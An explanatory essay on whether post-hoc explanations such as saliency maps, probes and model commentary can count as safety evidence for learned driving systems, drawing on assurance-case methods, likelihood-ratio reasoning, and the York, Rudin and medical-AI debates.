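# Whether post-hoc explanations can count as safety evidence for learned driving systems

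## Learned driving systems, explanations and safety cases

A learned driving system uses trained neural networks for perception, prediction or planning, either as separate modules or as a single network that covers the whole task. Training sets the networks' numerical weights, often many millions of them, and no engineer writes the rule that links a given camera image to a given braking action. Developers therefore produce explanations afterwards, such as heat maps over camera images, readings of a network's internal features, and generated sentences that give reasons for the model's output. Such an explanation is post hoc when nothing guarantees that it describes the process that produced the output.

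Safety engineers disagree about the value of post-hoc explanations. Some would accept them as supporting evidence that a car is safe, some would give them no weight, and some would use them only to suggest hazards that tests must then confirm. Much of the disagreement is factual, but part of it comes from loose use of the words "explanation" and "evidence".

### Modular stacks, end-to-end planners and driving VLAs

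A modular stack divides driving among components with interfaces that people have chosen. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction module estimates where those objects will go, and a planner picks a path for the controls to follow. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stanley, which won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, ran around thirty modules in six layers. When a modular car misbehaves, engineers can inspect what passed between the modules and find, say, that perception missed a pedestrian. The interfaces also discard information. If perception passes on only boxes around objects, no later module can recover what the boxes leave out.

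An end-to-end planner is a single network that turns sensor data into a trajectory, or directly into steering and braking commands. Its designers do not specify which intermediate facts it must represent, so it can use cues that an object list would leave out. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of an obscured car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. But the lack of intermediate outputs, they write, makes it much harder to trace an error to its origin or to explain why the model made a decision.

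A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) takes camera images and produces both text and a driving trajectory. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, which joins a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to an action head that turns its internal features into waypoints or control commands. The model either outputs the trajectory itself (a single-system design) or passes guidance to a separate planner that can enforce physical limits (a dual-system design). *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) names LINGO-2 and Alpamayo as models that can output commentary along with a planned path.

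### Three families of explanation

Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian at a marked crossing at dusk, and its developer wants to know why.

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, scores each region of the camera image by its supposed influence on the output. In the crossing scene, the pedestrian might score high and the shopfronts behind might score low. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, a guidance page on autonomous vehicles, say that many visual explanations in driving come from gradient methods. These methods work backwards through the network from output to input to estimate how strongly each part of the image affects the output.

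A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's internal features. Engineers record the features for many labelled scenes, fit the probe to predict "pedestrian present", and run it on the crossing scene. If it returns a probability of 0.97, the network's features very probably carried the information that a pedestrian was there. The engineers still don't know whether the part of the network that sets the speed used that information.

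Commentary is text that a driving model generates before, alongside or after a manoeuvre to describe the scene or give reasons for the action. At the crossing, it might read "slowing down, pedestrian about to cross". In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) call such a sentence a "double promise" that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing.

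Many driving VLAs write the text before choosing the action, so their commentary is not post hoc in time, but its link to the action still has to be shown. In Manalu and colleagues' formulation, the model first samples its reasoning c from p(c given x), where x contains the camera frames, the car's recent motion and any textual inputs. It then samples the trajectory a from p(a given c and x). Because the trajectory step receives x as well as c, a network could compute the path from images and motion alone and ignore c.

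Models also differ in how their text connects to the trajectory. AutoVLA decodes its trajectory from a context that includes the text, whereas ORION conditions its planner on an internal embedding and not on the words it has emitted. Testing whether the text affects the trajectory requires changing the text while holding the images fixed. Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving VLAs and found that changing the text's meaning moved the trajectory little compared with blanking the cameras.

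A rule-based planner can log the constraints it applied and the scores it gave to candidate paths. This log is not a post-hoc explanation, because it records the computation that chose the path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) turns such logs into training text for a driving VLA, aiming to close the "faithfulness gap" between a model's stated rationale and what actually determined its motion. However, the training text is only guaranteed to be faithful to the planner's computation. A network that has learned to imitate the logs may produce explanations that don't match its own computation, so they need the same check as any other commentary.

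### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on language processing, separates two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output.

Suppose the network slows at the crossing because of the painted stripes, and would have slowed even with no pedestrian there. A map that gives the pedestrian high scores is then plausible but unfaithful. The faithful map gives the stripes high scores, which looks wrong to a reviewer, but a safety engineer needs this map because the network may fail to slow for a pedestrian where the paint has worn away.

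An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing and so do better at their task, although by design the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

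Omeiza and Kunze report that driving researchers have mostly assessed explanations qualitatively, usually through user studies of qualities such as trust and intelligibility. These studies can show that passengers like an explanation, but they don't test whether it is faithful to the model. A test of faithfulness intervenes on the model, for example by erasing the input region that an explanation map scores highest and checking whether the output changes. However, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

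Requiring perfect faithfulness is probably a mistake. An explanation simplifies the model's computation, so a critic who looks for inputs where the two differ will find some. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather assess degrees of faithfulness for a particular model and task, or for a region of the input space. A developer could, for example, try to show that a method is faithful enough for crossings at dusk without showing that it is faithful enough for all inputs.

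### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a driving system, this environment is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer intends it to work.

Engineers need an argument because tests alone can rarely show that a system is safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the example of airliners, whose critical failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion hours. Establishing that rate by testing, with no other information, would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Aircraft still get certified because engineers have prior grounds for confidence in the design. Explanations appeal to developers of learned systems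 for a similar reason. If developers knew why the network slows the car at crossings at dusk, they would need fewer test runs to believe that it will keep doing so.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for autonomous systems that include machine learning, set out the vocabulary. A claim asserts a property of the system, and evidence is the factual material at the bottom of the case. An argument supplies the reasoning from evidence to claim, and a side claim states what must hold for that reasoning to work. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A fragment for the crossing, with invented numbers, might look like this:

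- Claim 1: at dusk, within its ODD, the car yields to pedestrians at marked crossings.
  - Claim 1.1: the car yielded in dusk trials. Evidence: 400 track runs without a failure to yield.
  - Claim 1.2: the car slows because of the pedestrian, and not because of something that usually accompanies one.
    - Claim 1.2.1: in 450 of 500 recorded dusk scenes, the highest saliency scores fell on the pedestrian. Evidence: the maps and the scoring records.
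  - Side claim: a car that passed these trials and slows because of the pedestrian will also yield at the dusk crossings in its ODD that nobody tried.

Claim 1 is still too vague to test. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, makes this point about the requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road". Developers must specify what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the system must detect one, and how many times in a row it can miss one before the car does something unsafe.

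The dispute about explanations concerns the step from claim 1.2.1 to claim 1.2. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured", which states what the evidence is, from a claim about "something useful", which states what it means. Counting where the high saliency scores fall settles claim 1.2.1, but inferring claim 1.2 from it requires a theory of how those scores relate to causes. They illustrate the risk with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to armour its aircraft. Among the parts examined on returning planes, the fuselage had the most bullet holes per square foot. The count was correct, but it didn't justify armouring the fuselage, because the sample contained only planes that had survived. The engines showed little damage because planes hit there had not come back.

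Defeaters can attack the fragment at several points, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them by target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false, such as that the network still slows the car after engineers erase the pedestrian from the recorded images. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as by showing that someone computed the maps on last month's weights. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference, such as by arguing that the pedestrian would have received high scores even in a network that ignored pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, also count insufficient evidence as undercutting. Under their method, a developer must answer every defeater through further analysis or by changing the system or the case, or else examine it and knowingly accept it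 as a residual doubt.

### How much a right-looking map is worth

The undercutting defeater has a numerical form. An observation E supports a claim C to the extent that P(E given C) exceeds P(E given not-C). The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds on the claim:

odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before × P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)

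In an invented example, C is the claim that the network is sound, meaning that it slows because of the pedestrian, and E is the observation that its saliency map looks right. If the map looks right for 90% of sound networks and 80% of flawed ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125. A reviewer who began at even odds would move to 1.125 to 1, a probability of about 53%, so the map provides almost no evidence that the network is sound.

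With the same figures, a map that looks wrong is more informative than one that looks right. It appears for 10% of sound networks and 20% of flawed ones, a ratio of 0.5, which lowers the probability that a network is sound from 50% to 33%. A method too weak to support a safety claim may therefore still be worth running as an alarm.

If a better method produced a right-looking map for only 10% of flawed networks, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and even odds would rise to a probability of 90%. The improvement comes entirely from lowering P(E given not-C), which is the harder figure to obtain because it requires building or finding flawed networks and examining their maps.

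Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging such cases, includes this comparison in the assessment. It uses several "confirmation measures" from philosophy to express how far evidence bears on a claim. Three of these measures have the following values for the invented maps, with even starting odds and base-10 logarithms.

| Measure | Formula | 80% of flawed networks look right | 10% of flawed networks look right |
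|---|---|---|---|
| Good | log [P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)] | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Keynes | log [P(C given E) / P(C)] | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | [P(E given C) − P(E given not-C)] / [P(E given C) + P(E given not-C)] | 0.06 | 0.80 |

All three measures are zero when the evidence is irrelevant. Bloomfield and Rushby compute the same value, 0.26, for an expert who moves from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9), and call it "rather lukewarm". They would then use a measure such as Good's to test how well the evidence discriminates. The better map does well on that measure, while the weaker one scores close to zero on all three.

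A reviewer's confidence after seeing the map does not measure how much the map contributed. A reviewer who was 95% sure beforehand ends at about 95.5%, so the reported confidence is high even though the map added only half a percentage point. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore first use measures such as Good's to check the discriminating power of the evidence, and only then take P(C given E) as the level of confidence.

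Collecting more maps adds less evidence than multiplying their ratios suggests. Twenty independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.125, would have a combined ratio of more than 10, but the maps are far from independent, because a flawed network whose map looked right at one crossing will probably produce a right-looking map at the next. Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. Rerunning the scenes with the pedestrian erased fits that description much better than a 501st map.

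These figures are subjective probabilities, and their precision can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend grades such as low, medium and high in most cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the measures to a safety case about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, points out that Bloomfield and Rushby do not set a pass mark.

### Hazard analysis, crash investigation and safety case

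The strength of evidence needed depends on the decision it supports. In a hazard analysis, engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards caused by insufficiencies in the function itself rather than by faults. Under this standard, engineers also look for triggering conditions, which are conditions in the driving scene that expose an insufficiency and lead to hazardous behaviour. If a map has high scores on the painted stripes, worn paint may be a triggering condition. Weak evidence is enough to justify testing this, since a wrong suggestion only wastes some test time, but it is not enough to rule the condition out, so a set of reassuring maps is a poor reason to leave worn paint off the test plan.

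A crash investigation concerns one past event. Suppose a car did not slow for a pedestrian, and the investigator has to decide whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and planned badly. Omeiza and Kunze list accident investigators and insurers among the people who need explanations, and cite a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to interrogate decision-making systems after an incident. An explanation of the crash has to be faithful only for this input, but it also has to distinguish between the two possible causes, because a mistake can put the blame on the wrong party and leave the real defect in the rest of the fleet.

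A safety case makes the widest claim, since it covers the whole ODD, including scenes that nobody has recorded. Burton considers a system acceptably safe if the share of possible ODD inputs for which it meets its guarantees, weighted by each input's probability, reaches a fixed acceptance criterion. He adds that nobody can characterise the distribution of driving inputs perfectly, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. His first category of evidence is direct measurement of failures. Because this will typically not be enough by itself, he adds a category for insufficiencies inside the model, where he mentions analysing a network's feature maps. Probes and saliency maps would most naturally belong in that category, alongside measured failure rates, but their faithfulness would still have to be argued.

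## The case for admitting explanations as supporting evidence

The main advocates of putting explanations into safety cases are John McDermid, Yan Jia, Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and Francis Rhys Ward of the University of York. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that because machine learning moves decisions from people to machines, someone has to show that the transfer is safe, and that explanations can be part of the evidence. They don't think explanations can justify a model's behaviour. An explanation may show that a feature strongly influences the output, but only the people who chose the data and trained the model can give reasons why it should.

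Pieced together from the York papers and from work on road testing, the argument runs:

1. Road testing alone cannot show that rare failures are rare enough.
2. Evidence about why a model behaves as it does helps to justify extending test results to untested cases.
3. Explanations supply some of that evidence.
4. Explanations therefore deserve a supporting place in the safety case.

### How many miles a road test would need

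Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Let R be the probability that a car completes a given mile without a fatality. The probability of completing n such miles in a row is R to the power n. Testers who want confidence C that the car is at least this reliable therefore need

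n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a fatality. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives R = 0.9999999891. At 95% confidence, n comes to about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and a single death along the way would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

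The arithmetic applies mainly to deaths, since more common harms take fewer miles to measure. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a system's injury rate is no higher. The 12.5 years also depends on fleet size, since 2,000 cars would cover the distance in under eight months. But those cars would already be on public roads, and a developer needs the evidence before releasing them. RAND accepts in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that it could be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many autonomous vehicles are in use. Retraining adds to the problem, because the old network's miles count towards the new one only if the developer can argue that the two behave alike.

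So the first premise holds for fatal crashes before release, but it doesn't favour explanations in particular. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need new methods of demonstrating safety, and those methods might be simulation or track trials instead.

### Equal accuracy, different features

Conventional safety-critical software starts from written requirements, and engineers check each stage of development against them. A learned model has no comparable specification, and McDermid and colleagues doubt that its assurance will ever become as rigorous. They expect explanations may therefore become more important.

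As an example, McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks of different designs on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient on a mechanical ventilator would be ready to come off it within the hour. On 231 further admissions, the networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate, so the test gave little reason to prefer either. The researchers then scored the influence of each input feature. By these scores, ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence on the first network's predictions, while things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths, had more. Age and gender had more influence on the second network's predictions.

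A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would have no reason to ask about age and gender. The example therefore supports the claim that explanations can add information to a test score. It less strongly supports the claim that they help extend test results to new cases, because McDermid and colleagues did not check whether the network with the more orthodox ranking also made fewer errors on unfamiliar kinds of patient. They also warn that a model that ignores gender can still be biased.

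### A safety argument for a ventilator model

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, took a network for the same task and built part of a safety argument around it. Timing matters because a patient who comes off too early may urgently need the breathing tube back, while one who stays on too long risks complications such as pneumonia. The network reads 25 features of the patient's condition and treatment. It scored 0.923 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The runner-up, a logistic regression that people can interpret directly, scored 0.827, and Jia and colleagues chose the network for its performance. The parts of their argument that matter here look like this:

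- The model meets the requirement for timely predictions.
  - The choice of trained model respects the requirement. Evidence: influence functions.
  - Validation shows that the model meets the requirement.
    - The model performs well. Evidence: the scores above.
    - The model relies on valid clinical associations. Evidence: feature importance.
    - The model is robust. Evidence: counterfactual examples.

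Influence functions estimate how the error on a test case t would change if a training case z counted for slightly more. If g is the gradient of a case's error with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, then

influence of z on t = − g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

and a positive value means that z makes the prediction for t worse. Jia and colleagues trained one version of the network with, and one without, patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. They picked a test patient on whom the versions disagreed, and whom the version trained on everyone had wrongly judged ready. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients who had needed the tube again. Jia and colleagues left that group out of the training data, a reasonable decision, though the influence scores behind it concern one test patient.

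They measured feature importance with DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation on a patient's data with its activation on a reference input, here the lowest recorded value of every feature. The patient's level of sedation, the oxygen fraction, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures had the highest average scores across the dataset. Clinicians and the medical literature, including a published checklist for weaning, supported this ranking.

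The counterfactual examples came from DiCE, a method that searches for small changes to the input that would reverse the prediction. DiCE found three altered records that reversed the model's advice to keep one 78-year-old woman on the ventilator. The smallest alteration changed five features, which Jia and colleagues read as a sign of robustness for this patient. They leave the general claim open because one patient is not enough. Even for her, the evidence is limited, because DiCE may have missed a reversal that needs only four changes.

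Explanations matter more to this argument than the word "supporting" suggests. The claims about clinical associations and robustness depend on them, although they don't replace the performance scores. The clinicians and the checklist confirmed a ranking that DeepLIFT had produced. If DeepLIFT had misdescribed the network, the claim about clinical associations would lose its support, even though the performance score would stay the same.

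Jia and colleagues call explanations valuable but not sufficient. They grant that a post-hoc explanation must differ from the model somewhere, because a completely faithful one could replace the model. They also report that researchers have no agreed measure for choosing between explanation methods. An explanation only describes what the model does, so a clinician still has to judge whether the model should do it. The model would often need clinical trials and regulatory approval before being used on patients, and critics object that this validation makes the explanations redundant.

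### From patient records to camera video

The structure of the argument can be applied to driving fairly easily. A developer can attach each explanation to a narrow claim and add, as Jia and colleagues do, a separate claim that the explanation method was a reasonable choice. This approach fits alongside AMLAS, a York method for assuring machine-learning components. Jia and colleagues' advice to regenerate explanations after every model update also applies to cars that receive new software.

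The feature ranking is much harder to transfer. Each of the 25 inputs has a name and means the same thing for every patient, so averaging the individual scores produces a ranking for the whole model. But the same pixel in a camera image may show a pedestrian in one frame and sky in the next, so averaging thousands of saliency maps would mix the two. A developer would first have to group the pixels into objects, and errors in the grouping would affect the ranking. Jia and colleagues themselves warn that the regions a saliency map highlights may not match concepts that mean something to people. For images, they prefer methods that measure how much a human-defined concept matters to a prediction.

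Counterfactuals are similarly difficult to apply to video. Lowering an airway pressure from 10 to 5 changes one number in a patient's record, but to remove a pedestrian from a video, an engineer has to invent the background behind them. The network may then respond to flaws in that background.

These differences matter because an assessor needs explanations of the whole model. McDermid and colleagues tabulate who needs which kind of explanation. For a regulator approving a system, they list only explanations of the model and its data. They mark explanations of single predictions as not applicable at that stage and assign them to others, such as accident investigators. They also report that, for complex models, methods for explaining single predictions are far more common than methods for explaining the whole model. A saliency map over one camera frame explains a single prediction, so a developer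 who wants to use such maps for approval must find a way to generalise from them.

The ventilator model also advises a clinician, who can examine the patient and reject the advice, whereas a car brakes or fails to brake before anyone could read an explanation. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations during the drive would help drivers, and see more use for them in analysing incidents. An explanation can therefore help prevent a crash only during development or assessment, when nobody yet knows which scene will lead to one.

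### Ward and Habli's pattern

A developer who wants to rely on explanations should be able to say why they are good enough for the purpose. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable argument for this. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and the developer supports it with narrower claims:

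- **Right method:** the method gives the type of explanation that the context requires and is suitably faithful to the model.
- **Right time:** the explanation arrives when someone needs it. For a diagnostic tool this may be alongside every prediction, whereas an autonomous vehicle may need to explain itself only after an incident.
- **Right audience:** the explanation reaches the people who need it, in the setting where they work.
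- **Right format:** those people can understand it and find it relevant.

Suppose a developer wants to give an assessor saliency maps for crossings at dusk. Getting them to the right person before release, in a readable form, is mostly a matter of organisation. Experiments are needed to establish whether the maps are faithful, and Ward and Habli's pattern includes a place for that answer but does not supply it. They cite work showing that even explanations that match a model closely can mislead, because they may miss causal relationships or change sharply after a small change in the input. Several quite different explanations may also match the model equally well.

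Their worked example, a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease, avoids the problem. One network turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and a second network makes a diagnosis from the map. Clinicians can inspect the map, and it is a faithful account of the system's overall logic because the second network takes it as input. Neither network has to be interpretable on its own. In driving, the closest equivalent is a modular stack's object list. An end-to-end planner has no such list, so its developer would have to defend a post-hoc method, and the example doesn't show how to do that.

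The pattern also establishes only that a model is interpretable enough, not that it is safe. Ward and Habli leave linking specific safety properties to specific explanation needs for future work. For the crossing, the argument would still have to show how an assessor who can see what the network responds to can conclude that the car will yield at untested crossings.

### Whether a defence meant for doctors helps assessors

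More recently, the philosophers of medicine Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) concede in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that such explanations only approximate a model's reasoning. They argue that the explanations can still help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. All three benefits concern the system's users, whereas an assessor judges the system itself.

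The evidence that explanations improve accuracy transfers least well to driving systems. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with saliency maps identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than with the black-box system alone. The maps helped them follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Nobody overrules a driverless car's individual predictions, and an assessor has to decide whether the whole network is sound. A relevant study would give assessors a mixture of sound and flawed networks and count how many they classified correctly. Although they defend explanations, Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations may not reliably reveal when a model depends on spurious correlations.

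Better understanding is a more promising benefit. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. An assessor could use this ability to predict whether the car will still slow at the crossing once the paint has worn away. The developer can check such a prediction by running the scene, so if an explanation regularly led to correct predictions, that would count in its favour.

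Hatherley and colleagues also ask why critics hold these explanations to a higher standard than human ones, since doctors' accounts of their own judgements often don't match how they reached them. An assessor can answer that engineers are able to check a network's explanation in ways that nobody can check a doctor's. For example, they can run the network on the same scene a thousand times, with and without the pedestrian.

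Hatherley and colleagues recommend justifying a system's decisions by combining post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which cover, for example, the design decisions behind the system and its makers' efforts to avoid bias. An assessor can use this material, but much of it would belong in a safety case anyway. Hatherley and colleagues also note that a good justification need not give the real reason for a decision. Their example is a manager who cites lack of budget when turning down a technical improvement, but whose real worry is how the change would affect the manager's own role. The budget may be a good reason to refuse, but finding the money would not change the manager's mind. A clinician may be able to work with such a justification, but an assessor who wants to know what the car will do at an untested crossing needs the real reason, because the car's behaviour there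 will depend on it.

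## The case for giving explanations no weight

Even the York researchers grant that a post-hoc explanation must differ from the model somewhere. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, starts from the same point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) but draws the much harsher conclusion that developers should stop explaining opaque models and build models that people can follow directly.

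### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin has in mind an explanation that is itself a model, simpler than the original and fitted to reproduce its outputs. Her argument runs:

1. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model, and nobody would need both.
2. Any simpler explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs.
3. The user cannot tell which inputs those are.
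4. The user therefore cannot trust the explanation, or trust the model because of it.

She gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. That average doesn't show which cases the explanation gets wrong. If dusk crossings make up 1% of a car's recorded scenes, an explanation could be wrong about every one of them and still agree with the model 90% of the time.

A developer can find some of an explanation's errors by running it and the model on the same recorded scenes and comparing their outputs. This comparison won't expose an explanation that matches the model's output but uses different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race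 only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The same confusion could arise at the crossing if nearly every recorded pedestrian stood on painted stripes, because "slows for pedestrians" and "slows for stripes" would then fit the recordings about equally well.

The argument also doesn't cover explanations that aren't meant to reproduce the network's output, such as saliency maps and probes. The statement that the pedestrian's pixels influenced the braking can be true even if it leaves out nearly everything the network did.

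Rudin objects that saliency maps show which part of an image matters to the network, but not how the network uses it. She prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem. A driving developer could make the same comparison by computing one map for braking and one for holding speed. If the pedestrian scores high in both, the braking map is weak evidence that the network brakes because of the pedestrian.

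### Ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* against making explanations a condition for selling medical AI. The reasons given in a post-hoc explanation need not be the actual reasons for a prediction, or even be causally related to them. Readers are then likely to wrongly believe that they understand the model better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". If this is right, an explanation can be worse than none, because an assessor who knows that a network is opaque will at least ask for more tests.

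Like Ward and Habli, they warn that a small change in the input can sharply change the explanation, and they add that even experts may be unable to account for the difference. Modern systems also combine several opaque components, so an investigator has to piece together partial explanations. A modular driving stack with separate networks for perception and prediction has this problem.

Most of this shows that explanations are not guaranteed to give a system's real reasons. Reasons that are "not necessarily" the real ones might still be the real ones most of the time, and only experiments can show how often.

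In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report that Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) find explanations useful for understanding a model's general behaviour but not its individual predictions. Users often cannot judge whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. Like the York researchers, Ghassemi and colleagues separate explanation from justification, as Hatherley and colleagues note.

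Cinà and colleagues defend explanations by arguing that the objection to individual explanations applies mostly to images, because a pixel, unlike an entry in a health record, means nothing by itself. When a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. The objection therefore still applies to camera-based cars, where a high score over a pedestrian may come from the person or from the crossing stripes between their feet.

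### The redundancy dilemma

If nobody has checked an explanation by intervening, nobody knows how often a flawed network would produce one that looks just as good, so its weight is unknown. Suppose engineers do check it, by erasing the pedestrian from the recording and rerunning the network, and find that the network no longer slows the car. The rerun is then the evidence, and the explanation seems to add nothing to it.

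Likelihood ratios show when this is right. Let E be the explanation, C the claim and I the result of the rerun. Once the engineers know I, the explanation changes the odds on C by the factor

P(E given C and I) / P(E given not-C and I)

The explanation is redundant when this factor is 1. Even when the factor differs from 1, the explanation adds little if the rerun has already nearly settled C, as happens when C is only the claim that the network would not have slowed in this scene without the pedestrian. The explanation can add more when C is broader, such as the claim that the network slows for pedestrians whatever the road markings. A network that slows only when it detects both a pedestrian and stripes would also stop slowing when engineers erase the pedestrian, so the rerun cannot rule out such a network. A map with high scores on the stripes might show that the network depends on them.

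A sceptic will answer that the engineers should erase the stripes too and rerun the system. Where a rerun is possible, it gives more direct evidence than a map does. Explanations therefore add something mainly where there are too many reruns to do, or where nobody can edit the scene realistically.

### The measuring-instrument reply

The best reply to the dilemma is that engineers could calibrate an explanation method like a thermometer. A manufacturer tests a thermometer at known temperatures, and its users then rely on it without checking each reading. Engineers could likewise build networks with known flaws, record how often the method produces reassuring maps for them, and apply that rate to a new network. They would then know how much weight to give the new network's maps before anyone intervened on the network.

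The test doesn't require a huge number of networks. Suppose engineers test 29 flawed networks and none produces a map that looks right. By the formula RAND applied to miles driven without a fatality, they can then say with 95% confidence that at most 10% of flawed networks produce such maps (ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4, rounded up to 29). But the result covers only cases that resemble the tested ones, and resemblance is harder to establish for networks than for temperatures.

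For an explanation method's validation to apply to a new network, that network has to resemble the ones used in testing. Retraining changes a network's weights and may change how it computes the same output, so validation on last year's planner helps only if the developer can argue that the method works equally well on this year's.

The validation scenes also have to resemble the scenes where the method will be used. *Solving the 'black box'*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports a comparison of seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating disease in medical images. The best method, Grad-CAM, overlapped with the reference outlines 24% less than the radiologists did on average, and the gap was largest for small or complex shapes. The comparison can't show whether poor overlap came from a bad map or from a model that used the wrong region. Still, it is a reason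 not to validate a method on pedestrians ten metres away and then rely on it for distant ones, who fill only a few pixels.

Finally, the planted flaws have to resemble the real ones, and engineers can plant only the flaws they have thought of. A method that exposes a network's reliance on stripes may miss its reliance on other cars slowing down. Suppose the maps look right for 90% of sound networks and for 50% of networks with the new flaw, rather than the 10% measured for planted flaws in validation. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, but the reviewer cannot tell this from the maps. A reviewer who starts at even odds should end up 64% confident that the network is sound, not 90%.

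The instrument reply therefore resolves the dilemma in principle, but only for a developer who has done this work. Until then, the weight an explanation deserves is unknown, and an assessor can reasonably give it none, because the developer has to make the argument in a safety case.

### Trials, test tracks and monitors

Sceptics disagree about what should replace explanations. Babic and colleagues accept opaque models if trials show that they work. They want regulators to examine how a medical device performs when its intended users operate it, and they want well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They point out that many doctors prescribe approved drugs while knowing little about the trials behind them.

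Cinà and colleagues call the choice between explanation and evaluation a false dichotomy, because thorough evaluation should be the default with or without explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation might lead developers to discard an implausible model before a trial begins.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests something like a driving test for cars, held in varied light and weather with a qualified observer. Test sites alone cannot cover enough conditions, so developers would also need highly accurate simulations of the car and its surroundings. A technical committee could keep changing the scenarios to stop developers from tuning a system to pass them. After release, developers would report crashes and near misses to an independent body.

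Such a programme would catch many defects whose causes nobody understands. It would still require extrapolation, because fatal crashes are too rare for their rate to be measured before release. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem partly because it can make generalisation harder to ensure. The same worry applies to a car that has passed every scenario on the list.

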